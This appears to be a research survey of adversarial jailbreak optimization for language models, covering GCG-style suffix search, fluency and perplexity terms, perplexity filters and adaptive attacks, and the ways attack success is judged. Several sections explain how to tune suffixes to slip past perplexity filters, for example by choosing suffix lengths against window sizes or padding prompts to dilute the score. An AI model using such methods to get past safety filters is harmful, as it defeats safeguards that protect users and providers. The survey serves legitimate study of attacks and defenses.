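# Fluency and perplexity terms in adversarial prompt objectives

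## Jailbreak objectives and perplexity: the basic definitions

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it should refuse. Users wrote the earliest ones by hand, often as role-play. Since 2023 researchers have also generated jailbreaks with programs that try many versions of a text and keep those that lower a numerical score, called the objective. The first objectives that worked reliably against chat models measured only how close the model was to complying. Minimizing them produced gibberish, which a filter can recognize by its high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Researchers then added a fluency term, a part of the objective that rewards text to which a language model assigns high probability. This is also called a readability, naturalness or perplexity term.

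### Tokens, refusals and suffixes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It generates text by picking a token, appending it to the sequence and repeating. The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given all the tokens before it.

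Models learn from text that includes harmful material, so developers train them further before release to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods, which include fine-tuning on safety examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training makes a refusal the probable answer, but the model can still write a harmful one, and an attacker who can shift the probabilities may get it to do so.

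Many automatic attacks leave the request unchanged and append an adversarial suffix, which is text optimized to make the target model (the model under attack) comply. The attacker controls only the user's message, which a chat system places in a template, usually after the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and before a marker for the start of the model's answer.

### The attack loss

A search needs a number to lower. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, based theirs on the probability that the target model begins its answer with an affirmation that repeats the request. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse requests for a lentil soup recipe. The wanted opening would be "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup", and the attack loss is the negative logarithm of its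 probability:

attack loss = −log p(wanted opening | request + suffix)

With natural logarithms, an opening of probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, one of probability 0.72 has a loss of 0.33, and one of probability 1 has a loss of zero. A lower loss means a stronger attack, judged only by the opening.

The loss targets the opening of the answer rather than the recipe itself because a request has many acceptable answers. A loss that targeted one of them would push the model towards wording that may be improbable for it. It would also be useless for other requests, and Zou and colleagues wanted a suffix that works on many. They expected a model that has begun with an affirmation to go on to give the rest of the answer. The opening also repeats the request because, if the loss covered only the first word, a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke could raise the probability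 of "Sure" just as well.

The expectation often holds, but the attack loss is only a proxy for compliance. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, found that Gemma-7b, a small Google model, soon gave the wanted opening a high probability under attack but then often refused immediately after it, though only when they ran it with a safety-oriented system prompt. Earlier, Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on models they had not optimized against. Success on those models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the original models levelled off, which they took as a sign of overfitting. Two suffixes with the same attack loss can therefore differ considerably in what they elicit and in which models they work on.

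### GCG in outline

Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust a suffix by tiny amounts, the way one can adjust the pixels of an image. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search method of Zou and colleagues, instead swaps whole tokens in a suffix of fixed length, 20 tokens in their experiments. At each step, the program uses the gradient of the attack loss to estimate roughly how the loss would change if a different token were placed at each position. It shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates for each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It then draws 512 of these at random, runs the target model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. It repeats this process for 500 steps.

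Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, a single suffix that Zou and colleagues optimized on 25 harmful requests also worked on 84% of 100 further requests, a strong result for its time. But the attack loss doesn't account for how readable the suffix is. Readable text makes up a tiny share of all possible 20-token sequences, and the search produces gibberish because nothing steers it towards that share.

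### Perplexity

Perplexity puts a number on this. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model, the scoring model, gives to each token of a text. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all tokens before it) )

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61, which add up to 5.99. The average is 1.50, and its exponential, the perplexity, is about 4.5. Multiplying the four probabilities (0.0025), inverting the product (400) and taking the fourth root gives the same result. A perplexity of 4.5 means that the scoring model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens each time. Some papers use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which is 1.5 in this example, as *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks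 Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) does for its filter.

A text's perplexity depends on the scoring model and the preceding context. If another scoring model gives the third token a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the perplexity of the same four tokens rises from 4.5 to 8. If the first token had a probability of 0.5 only because of the words before it, scoring it without those words might lower that probability to 0.02, which would raise the perplexity from 4.5 to 10. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how much context can limit the next token with an example in which many tokens are readable after "by", but hardly any except "ing" are readable after "by inject".

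Perplexity also depends on which stretch of text is scored. Suppose a suffix of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 1,000 and follows 80 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 10. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of about 25, because perplexity averages over all 100 tokens. Windowed perplexity avoids this dilution by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately and using the highest value. Jain and colleagues used windows of ten tokens.

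A perplexity filter flags or blocks prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary prompts that it wrongly flags. Like perplexities, thresholds do not carry over between scoring models. Boreiko and colleagues set theirs at 38,276, much higher than the values above, but their scoring model relies only on counts of how often pairs of neighboring tokens occur in a large text collection. They chose the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They used such a crude model partly so that attacks on different models could be compared. Self-perplexity, where the target model itself computes the score, doesn't allow this comparison because the scoring model changes with each target.

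### The general objective

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, give the combined objective in its plainest form:

objective = attack loss + λ × fluency term

Here λ is the fluency weight. The fluency term is the negative log-probability of the suffix given the request, computed with a separate pre-trained model. A suffix that continues the request naturally therefore scores better than one that reads well alone but does not follow from the request.

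The lentil soup chatbot example shows how the weight affects which suffix is preferred. Suppose a gibberish suffix brings the attack loss down to 0.33 but has an average negative log-probability of 7 per token (a perplexity of about 1,100). A readable suffix averages 2.3 per token (a perplexity of 10), but its attack loss is 1.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2 for the wanted opening. If the fluency term is this average and its weight is 0.1, the total is 1.03 for the gibberish suffix and 1.84 for the readable one, so the gibberish is preferred. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are 3.83 and 2.76, so the readable suffix is preferred even though it is the weaker attack. The order flips at a weight of about 0.27. The weight determines how much extra attack loss a given gain in fluency can offset, but it doesn't guarantee that the suffix will be fluent or that the attack will work.

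Published fluency weights are hard to compare because papers define the combined loss differently. Jain and colleagues multiply the attack loss by 1 − α and the perplexity loss by α. Dividing by 1 − α gives an equivalent fluency weight of α/(1 − α), so α = 0.1 corresponds to a weight of 0.11. At α = 1, the objective contains no attack loss. Paulus and colleagues sum the negative log-probabilities of the suffix tokens instead of averaging them, which makes the fluency term for a 20-token suffix twenty times as large at the same nominal weight. They also divide each token's contribution in the wanted opening by its position, so the first words count most.

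### Penalty, hard limit and confined search

The weighted sum only penalizes perplexity, so an improbable token may still enter the suffix if it lowers the attack loss enough. Under a hard limit, a lower attack loss cannot make up for exceeding the limit. Boreiko and colleagues accept a prompt as a jailbreak only if its perplexity stays below the threshold in a rolling window of eight tokens. Reducing perplexity further has no benefit under this rule, so an attack can let it rise to just below the threshold.

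Fluency can also come from a search confined to likely tokens. BEAST, a method from Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, builds the suffix from left to right. It draws the candidates for each next token from the target model's own probability distribution and ranks the results by attack loss alone. The objective contains no fluency term, yet improbable tokens seldom make it into the pool of candidates. (Somewhat confusingly, Sadasivan and colleagues write their attack loss as a perplexity too. It is the perplexity of the wanted opening, so it measures the model's answer and has nothing to do with how the prompt reads.)

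These differences also separate two methods that different teams published in 2023 under the name AutoDAN. Zhu and colleagues generate a suffix token by token using gradients, and score each candidate token by a weighted sum of a jailbreak objective and a readability objective, which acts as a penalty. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, start from handcrafted jailbreak prompts. A genetic algorithm recombines their sentences and replaces words with near-synonyms, and a language model rephrases the results. The fitness score is GCG's attack loss with the sign reversed and has no perplexity term. Any readability comes from the starting texts and the permitted edits, so this is a loose form of confined search. Sadasivan and colleagues call Liu's method AutoDAN-1 and Zhu's AutoDAN-2. From here on, AutoDAN alone means Zhu's method, and Liu's goes by its authors' name for the full version,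 AutoDAN-HGA (for hierarchical genetic algorithm).

### Access and adaptive attacks

An attacker with white-box access has the target model's parameters and can compute gradients, as GCG requires. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read answers, and must either use trial and error or optimize a prompt against an open model and hope it transfers to the target. Paulus and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who sees the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients. Jain and colleagues use it for an attacker who lacks the target model's parameters and key parts of the defense, such as the detection model. The two usages are easy to confuse because only the second concerns what the attacker knows about the defense.

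An adaptive attack is designed to get past a specific defense that the attacker knows about. Against a perplexity filter, the obvious adaptation is to add a fluency term to the attack's objective. Ordinary GCG has no such term, so blocking it doesn't show that a filter can block an adaptive attack.

### Success rates and judges

Two collections of test requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, recur throughout this literature. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful requests for it to comply with. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviors in seven categories, 110 of them with images.

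The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the attack obtains a compliant answer, as decided by a stated judge. The rate can also change with how successes are counted, even if the judge stays the same. One suffix from Zou and colleagues succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5. When they tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any worked, the rate was 86.6%.

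String matching is the judge that needs the least compute. It searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts an answer without them as a success. The method is reproducible, but Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls it a weak proxy, because an answer can avoid every listed phrase and still contain nothing useful. Mazeika and colleagues found that the measured success rate also changes by up to 30% with the number of tokens the target model may generate, which earlier papers had not standardized. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained a version of Llama 2 13B as a classifier to judge the answers.

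Using language models as judges does not resolve how to measure jailbreak success, partly because the judges' designers define success differently. The HarmBench classifier counts any clear attempt at the behavior, even one that contains faulty code, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure safety training separately from competence. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) presents a judge that scores how much useful information the answer gives, and reports that earlier automated judges considerably overstated success compared with human judges. The paper's explanation is that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable.

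Even the wording of the judge's instructions affects the reported success rate. Boreiko and colleagues labeled 2,000 answers by hand and compared several judges against those labels. With the instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench, Llama3-70B missed 42% of the real successes and counted 3% of the failures as successes. With instructions that Boreiko and colleagues wrote, which list approximate categories of harm, the same model missed 6% of the successes and counted 10% of the failures as successes. For an attack that truly succeeds half the time, those error rates would produce reported success rates of about 30% and 52%.

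A judge's error rates also vary from one test to another. Mu tested six judges on answers that people had labeled, including a set of 330 with no outright refusals, of which 73 were real successes. On that set, the JailbreakBench judge, this time running on a different language model, agreed with the human labels in 85.5% of cases, but more than a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures. Mu's figures imply about 30 false successes and 18 missed ones. These errors partly cancel, so the judge would report a success rate of about 26%, close to the 22% from the human labels, even though 48 of its verdicts are wrong. The same figures imply that the judge missed about 25% of the successes and wrongly accepted about 12% of the failures, whereas Boreiko and colleagues measured 42% and 3% on other answers. No fixed correction will therefore convert one paper's success rate into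 another's, and a comparison between two attacks is safest when the same judge has scored both on the same requests.

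## Fluency terms before chatbot jailbreaks, 2021 to mid-2023

Researchers wanted fluent adversarial text before anyone put a perplexity filter in front of a chatbot. Much of the earlier work attacked text classifiers, models that assign a text to a category such as "sports news" or "positive review". Such an attack succeeds only if the altered text still means the same to a person, since otherwise the classifier's new label may be correct. Attackers also wanted readers not to notice the change. A separate line of work, prompt tuning, searches for text that makes a model better at a task. Researchers in that area wanted readable text so they could learn why some prompts work.

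### Preserving meaning in attacks on classifiers

Attacks on image classifiers keep a change invisible by limiting how far pixel values move. Text has no comparable measure, because inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) therefore includes both fluency and similarity of meaning in the objective of its attack, GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack).

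To make gradient descent possible on discrete tokens, GBDA gives each position in the text a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. A language model turns every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. A position that is 70% "film" and 30% "movie" can thus enter the model as a weighted average of two embeddings. The program adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent, adding random noise so that the mixtures resemble draws of single tokens (the Gumbel-softmax method). It then draws actual texts from the finished distributions until one fools the classifier. The objective, averaged over the noisy draws, is:

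GBDA objective = margin loss + λ_lm × fluency term + λ_sim × (1 − BERTScore)

The margin loss compares the classifier's score for the correct label with its highest score for any other label, and reaches zero once a wrong label outscores the correct one by a set margin. The fluency term is the negative log-probability of the text, summed over its tokens. BERTScore matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the altered text, using contextual embeddings, and gives rare words more weight. Guo and colleagues set the fluency weight to 1 and chose similarity weights between 20 and 200.

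On 1,000 news items, GBDA cut the accuracy of BERT, a Google model adapted to sort news by topic, from 95.1% to 2.5%. Distributions optimized on another model, GPT-2, still cut BERT's accuracy to 8.8%, using 107 queries per text. BERT-Attack, an earlier word-substitution method, cut it to 10.6% using 213 queries per text.

There is much less evidence for the fluency term itself, only two news items attacked with and without the term. In one of them, "European Commission" became "eurozone Union" with the term and "Thecom Commission" without it. Guo and colleagues did not report how the term affected the success rate, but they did report that a higher weight on the similarity constraint meant more queries for the same drop in accuracy.

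Neither constraint guarantees that the meaning survives. In one published example, the classifier had to decide whether a sentence follows from the statement that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official criteria values where these are available. GBDA changed "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water" to "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. The new answer is arguably right for the new sentence, so the classifier may not have made an error.

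GBDA can also only replace tokens, so it cannot repair a sentence that needs an extra word. Its scoring model must use the same tokens as the classifier. BERT does not predict text from left to right, so Guo and colleagues had to train a scoring model for it. *TextGrad* (2022), which presents a later gradient-based attack, notes that GBDA depends on this extra model and sets no hard limit on edits. The other attacks in its comparison could change at most 25% of a text's words. GBDA has nonetheless remained a baseline. *SPARTA* (2025) applies it to models that mark out objects in images from written descriptions, where a fluency weight of 1 gave better results than 0 or 0.5.

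### Triggers that should escape notice

A universal trigger is a short text that makes a classifier err on almost any input. It cannot fit the meaning of every input, so a fluency term can only make the trigger itself read well. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, applied this idea to classifiers that work by filling a gap: the model reads a review followed by "It was [mask]" and chooses between "good" and "bad". Their search runs on the general model RoBERTa-large with Wikipedia text, before any training on the classification task. It looks for a trigger that makes the model miss the hidden word:

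LinkPrompt objective = −(prediction loss on the hidden word) + α × fluency term

fluency term = −(average probability of each trigger token given the earlier ones)

The average starts at the second token. As written, it uses probabilities where perplexity uses their logarithms, so a single very unlikely token worsens it much less than it worsens perplexity. Suppose a five-token trigger has four scored tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.000001. Its average is 0.675, which is better than the 0.5 of a trigger whose four scored tokens all have probability 0.5. But its perplexity is about 34, which is much worse than the second trigger's perplexity of 2.

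Xu and Wang compared LinkPrompt with AToP, an earlier attack equivalent to α = 0. On each of six tasks, at least one positive α flipped more correct answers than AToP, though this means choosing the best α after seeing the results. One five-token LinkPrompt trigger reads "Related Articles Sega Console Controller". ChatGPT judged texts with LinkPrompt triggers the more natural in 52% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the task and trigger length. Human evaluations were less favorable, and Xu and Wang list the triggers' lack of naturalness among their method's limitations.

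They also tested a defense that removes outlier words. It deletes each word in turn, recomputes the text's perplexity with GPT-2 large, and permanently removes the word if its absence lowers perplexity by more than a threshold. Averaged over weak and strong triggers, LinkPrompt lost less success than AToP on both film reviews and hate speech. But the averages combine opposite effects on film reviews, where the success rate of the strong five-token triggers fell from 99.8% to 46.1% and that of the weak ones rose from 51.0% to 63.5%. The filter probably caused some of that rise by deleting useful words, since even without an attack it lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews and 16 on hate speech.

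A fairer comparison uses triggers that were about equally strong before filtering. Three such pairs can be recovered from the published rates and changes:

| Task, trigger length | AToP, before and after | LinkPrompt (strong triggers), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 3 tokens | 52.2% → 27.8% | 52.4% → 31.7% |
| Hate speech, 3 tokens | 79.1% → 50.1% | 78.0% → 35.2% |
| Hate speech, 7 tokens | 74.7% → 43.0% | 76.2% → 50.8% |

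LinkPrompt lost slightly less in two of the pairs and much more in the third. The fluency term therefore gave no consistent protection, perhaps because a trigger that reads well alone still doesn't fit the surrounding text.

### Readable prompts as a means of interpretation

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, wanted to know what effective prompts have in common. AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient-based search, produced prompts that raised accuracy but were gibberish, which made them hard to interpret. The alternative that Shi and colleagues developed, FluentPrompt, looks for five or ten tokens that help GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) classify the text after them. It minimizes:

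−λ_task × log p(correct label word | prompt, input) − λ_fluency × log p(prompt)

The two weights sum to 1. Both probabilities come from GPT-2 large, so the fluency term is based on self-perplexity. At each step, the program moves the prompt's embeddings along the gradient, adds noise that shrinks over time, and replaces each result with the nearest real token's embedding. Because of the noise, different runs produce different prompts, which gave Shi and colleagues a varied set to analyze.

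Without a prompt, GPT-2 large classified 66.5% of film reviews correctly. A five-token gibberish prompt raised this to 87.6% but had a perplexity of over a million. The prompt `Kubrick, "The Shining`, produced by FluentPrompt, reached 87.5% with a perplexity of 13.1. For ten-token prompts, adding a fluency term with a weight of 0.003 raised accuracy from 87.6% to 88.9% on film reviews, from 75.3% to 86.4% on product reviews and from 74.6% to 76.4% on news topics.

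These gains came with only a modest improvement in fluency. The best weight, 0.003, was the smallest of the five positive weights tried. On film reviews it lowered the average log-perplexity from 13.75 to 9.86, or perplexity from about 940,000 to about 19,000. Most prompts at this setting must have been far less readable than the Kubrick example.

Even so, the readable prompts were useful for analysis. Many contained words from the subject area. Some prompts for reviews contained negative words such as "disappointing", which suggested that they offset a bias towards the positive label. Shi and colleagues then optimized prompts directly for relevance and balanced answers, using no labeled examples. These prompts were on average 5.2 percentage points more accurate than an earlier method that also needed no labels.

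None of the prompts stated the task, which Shi and colleagues thought might be because GPT-2 large had not been trained to follow instructions. The result also gives little evidence of how much a fluency requirement hinders an attacker. Words about films are both likely text and helpful for classifying film reviews, so improving one part of the objective can also improve the other. A jailbreak, by contrast, has to produce an answer that safety training has made improbable.

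### Prompts that elicit a chosen output

The work closest to jailbreaking in this period came from Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They searched for prompts that make a model produce a specified output, such as a toxic comment or a senator's name, so that developers could find failures before release. (Perez and colleagues had taken another route in 2022, using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write such prompts, with a penalty for drifting from ordinary text.)

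Their search method, ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent), updates one token at a time. It estimates the effect of every possible replacement by averaging gradients taken at 32 random tokens, computes the exact objective for the 32 most promising candidates and keeps the best. GCG later used a similar shortlist, but with randomly chosen positions. When the output and any opening words of the prompt are fixed in advance, ARCA with the fluency term in effect maximizes:

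λ_out × log p(output | prompt) + λ_perp × average log p(prompt token | earlier prompt tokens)

Jones and colleagues credit the second term to Guo and colleagues, but ARCA averages the log-probabilities while GBDA sums them, so the same weight has less effect in ARCA.

ARCA was the strongest of the three search methods that Jones and colleagues compared. For three-token toxic outputs from GPT-2, it succeeded in 58% of runs, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. These rates exclude outputs for which no run of any method found a prompt. With those included, every method succeeded less than half the time. Jones and colleagues ran all these tests without the fluency term, which they added afterwards because many of the prompts were gibberish. They tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 but reported only selected examples, so the paper doesn't measure how the term affected success rates.

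Much of the readability of ARCA's prompts came from opening words that Jones and colleagues wrote themselves. In the prompt "Did you hear that quantum predicted miniature", which GPT-2 completed with "black hole", ARCA chose only the last three words. Zhu and colleagues describe ARCA's readable prompts as at most three tokens long and too short for a jailbreak. The ARCA paper states no such limit, and its experiments used prompts of two to eight tokens. One of its examples without a fixed opening, "Hold immigrants unlawfully and", is fairly readable and has at least four tokens. The three-token maximum is therefore slightly too low, but it is roughly right, because most of the longer prompts that ARCA wrote without a fixed opening are lists of loosely related words. Jones and colleagues did not test whether the readable prompts were too short for a jailbreak.

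Jones and colleagues found that the choice of model affects readability. Prompts optimized on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J had a log-perplexity 0.6 to 5 points lower, as scored by GPT-3, than those optimized on GPT-2. Their perplexity was therefore lower by a factor of about 2 to 150, although the search did not reward fluency. Jones and colleagues suggested that better language models in the fluency term could make prompts more natural still. When the objective included a neural toxicity classifier, the search found non-toxic text that the classifier rated as toxic, so they replaced the classifier with a simpler score that rates each token separately.

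By mid-2023, fluency terms had produced readable edits to classifier inputs and some readable prompts of up to ten tokens. The targets were classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, none of them trained to refuse harmful requests. GCG's suffixes were 20 tokens long and had to overcome refusal training. Nobody had yet shown that a search could overcome it with readable text.

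## The first perplexity filters and the first adaptive test, 2023

Zou and colleagues released GCG and its code in July 2023. In August, *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) measured how well perplexity separates GCG prompts from ordinary ones. In September, Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters against GCG, then tried to get past them by adding a fluency term to GCG's objective. That attempt mostly failed, and a year later other researchers still cited it as evidence that an optimizer could not make a prompt both fluent and effective.

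### Scoring GCG prompts with GPT-2

Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG's public code on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with 67 harmful requests from AdvBench. This produced 1,407 adversarial prompts in 50 hours on a single GPU. They compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven datasets of reading passages with questions, training instructions for chat models, programming tasks and messages from conversations with GPT-4. They used GPT-2 to compute a single perplexity for each whole prompt.

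Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The lowest scores, below 18, came from prompts that still ended in GCG's starting suffix, a row of 20 exclamation marks. Every other GCG prompt scored above 200. Alon and Kamfonas counted only these higher-scoring prompts as attacks, and they included the ones that failed on Vicuna because a provider would want to notice those too.

Ordinary prompts in correct English mostly had far lower perplexity than the attacks, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematical expressions, misspellings or words from other languages. A reply such as "continue" is natural in a conversation, but GPT-2 scored each message without the conversation before it.

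Any single threshold therefore misses some attacks or flags some ordinary prompts. To compare filters, Alon and Kamfonas used the F2 score, which combines recall (the share of attacks that the filter catches) with precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks) and gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The best single threshold was 997. On the test data, a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2% and one of 400 scored 83.3%.

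The paper does not state the false positive rate behind these scores, but the rate can be estimated from the scores and the size of the test set. A threshold of 400 must have flagged about 1% of the ordinary prompts, and a threshold of 1,000 between 0.1% and 0.3%. Ordinary prompts outnumbered attacks in the test set by about 70 to 1, so even a 1% rate meant that roughly four in ten flagged prompts were ordinary. That proportion would be higher on a real service, where attacks are presumably much rarer. The ordinary prompts may also have been easy to classify, because only 4% were chat messages, which include the short replies that tend to have high perplexity.

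### Adding prompt length

Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false positives by training a classifier on both a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. Length helped because GCG appends its suffix to a complete request, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were very short.

The classifier scored 94.2% on the test data. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks, and the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged only one of about 26,000 ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas attribute every miss to human-written jailbreaks, but their table also lists the four missed GCG prompts. The classifier did much better than any plain threshold. However, this result applies to GCG with its default settings, since the classifier learned what those prompts look like, including their length. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that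 longer optimization might change the perplexities, and that a search with a fluency term would probably lower them.

Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that their classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. These came from a public collection of 79 prompts that, according to its compiler, had worked on GPT-4. Their perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text, and length did not distinguish them either. Alon and Kamfonas also mention a 2020 attack on grammar-analysis models whose objective included GPT-2 perplexity, and concede that their proposal would be irrelevant to any attack whose prompts matched the perplexity of human text.

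### Plain and windowed filters

Jain and colleagues tested self-perplexity filters on five open chat models with six or seven billion parameters: Vicuna, Falcon-Instruct, Guanaco, ChatGLM and MPT-Chat. The plain filter applies a threshold to the whole prompt, and the windowed filter to each stretch of ten tokens.

Because of dilution, the two can give very different scores. Suppose a prompt consists of 80 ordinary tokens with a mean loss (negative log-probability per token) of 3, followed by a 20-token suffix with a mean loss of 9:

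- whole prompt: (80 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 100 = 4.2, and exp(4.2) ≈ 67
- a window inside the suffix: exp(9) ≈ 8,100

The ordinary part alone has a perplexity of about 20, so the suffix only triples the perplexity of the whole prompt, but a window inside the suffix has a perplexity about 400 times that of the ordinary part. A window that lies half in the suffix has a mean loss of 6 and a perplexity of about 400, so windows must be short enough to fit inside the suffix. But if they are very short, a single rare word can push an ordinary prompt over the threshold.

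Dilution gets stronger as the ordinary text gets longer. With 480 ordinary tokens instead of 80, the perplexity of the whole prompt falls to about 26. *LatentBreak* (2025), a paper on a different attack, describes a real case and attributes the weak signal in whole-prompt perplexity to a template of about 500 tokens around a suffix of about 25.

An attacker can also lower a prompt's perplexity on purpose by adding text to it. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended GCG with a loss that makes refusals less likely, and its suffixes were gibberish too. Averaged over four target models, the prompts had a perplexity of about 49,000. Putting extra text before the request reduced this to about 1,200, compared with about 740 for Wikipedia text. The paper reports no success rate for the lengthened prompts, so it shows that padding can hide a suffix from a plain filter, but not whether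 the attack still works. It also did not test a windowed filter, which should still have detected the suffix because the suffix had not changed.

Jain and colleagues set both thresholds using AdvBench's harmful requests without any suffix. The plain threshold was the highest perplexity of any request, and the windowed threshold was the highest perplexity of any window within a request. Neither filter therefore flags an AdvBench request on its own, which makes sense if the filter is supposed to detect the suffix and leave refusing the request to the model. But one unusual request can determine the threshold, and AdvBench contains mostly short, plain English sentences, so it provides little evidence of how code or a table would score.

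They then optimized 20-token GCG suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco together and tested them on all five models. The attacks succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna, 96% to Guanaco and 70% to Falcon, but on only 12% to MPT and 4% to ChatGLM. The windowed filter caught every attack prompt, and the plain filter missed only 1% of those sent to ChatGLM. AdvBench requests are short, so the suffixes made up a large share of each prompt, which probably explains why dilution did not help the attack here.

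### The adaptive test

Jain and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the filter and GCG minimized a weighted sum:

adaptive loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × perplexity loss

They tried α values of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, measured success on 100 AdvBench requests and judged it by string matching.

Attack success dropped quickly as α rose, and at the higher values it fell below the rate for the same requests with no suffix. Jain and colleagues describe α = 0.1 as the largest value before the attack became ineffective. At this value, almost all the attack prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

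A lower average perplexity was evidently not enough to get past the windowed filter. A single very improbable stretch in a 20-token suffix can trigger the filter, even if another stretch is fluent. The perplexity term in GCG's objective was an average over tokens, so it put no extra weight on the least probable stretch.

Jain and colleagues also tried shorter suffixes, which contain fewer tokens that must fit together. With α at 0.1 and a window of ten tokens, they report these averages:

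| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Share that passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

The ten-token suffixes were the most successful and the hardest to detect. A very short suffix gives the attacker few tokens to change, but a longer one makes the search harder. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token suffixes and 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes. The budget for each length was the same, 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models. Jain and colleagues point out that with a fixed budget, extra tokens do not necessarily improve an attack.

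Windows of ten tokens worked better on average across the three suffix lengths than windows of 2, 5, 15 or 20. An attacker who knows the window length can choose the suffix length accordingly, so a defender would have to test a window against several suffix lengths before relying on it.

These results omit the figure that matters most to a defender, the share of attacks that both passed the filter and succeeded. For ten-token suffixes, that share cannot exceed 32%, and it would be about 17% if passing and succeeding were independent. Without any suffix, Vicuna complied with 5% of the requests and Guanaco with 31%, an average of 18%. The adaptive attack may therefore have raised the success rate against the windowed filter considerably or not at all.

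The plain filter did worse. Suffixes of 20 tokens almost always passed it and succeeded 32% of the time, so close to a third of requests should have got through and received a compliant answer. That rate is well below GCG's without a fluency term, but probably still above the rate with no suffix. The comparison is loose because Jain and colleagues do not say which models the 32% averages over. They conclude that the defense succeeds even against an attacker who knows everything about it, but their figures support this much better for the windowed filter than for the plain one.

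### Ordinary prompts that the filters flagged

Jain and colleagues measured false positives by running both filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark for chat models. The table shows the share of prompts flagged, calculated from their pass rates.

| Target and scoring model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
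| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The averages hide high false positive rates on the two models where GCG succeeded most often. The windowed filter flagged about one in seven ordinary prompts to Vicuna and one in six to Guanaco. ChatGLM had the fewest false positives with a windowed filter, but GCG rarely succeeded on it even without a filter.

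These rates are many times higher than those Alon and Kamfonas's scores imply for a plain threshold. The two results are compatible because they use different scoring models, ordinary prompts and thresholds. Alon and Kamfonas chose their best threshold using both attacks and ordinary prompts. The AdvBench thresholds flag anything less predictable than the least predictable part of a set of plain requests, so they flag many legitimate instructions. A higher threshold would flag fewer of these but let more of the adaptive attacks through. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) still warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause many false positives.

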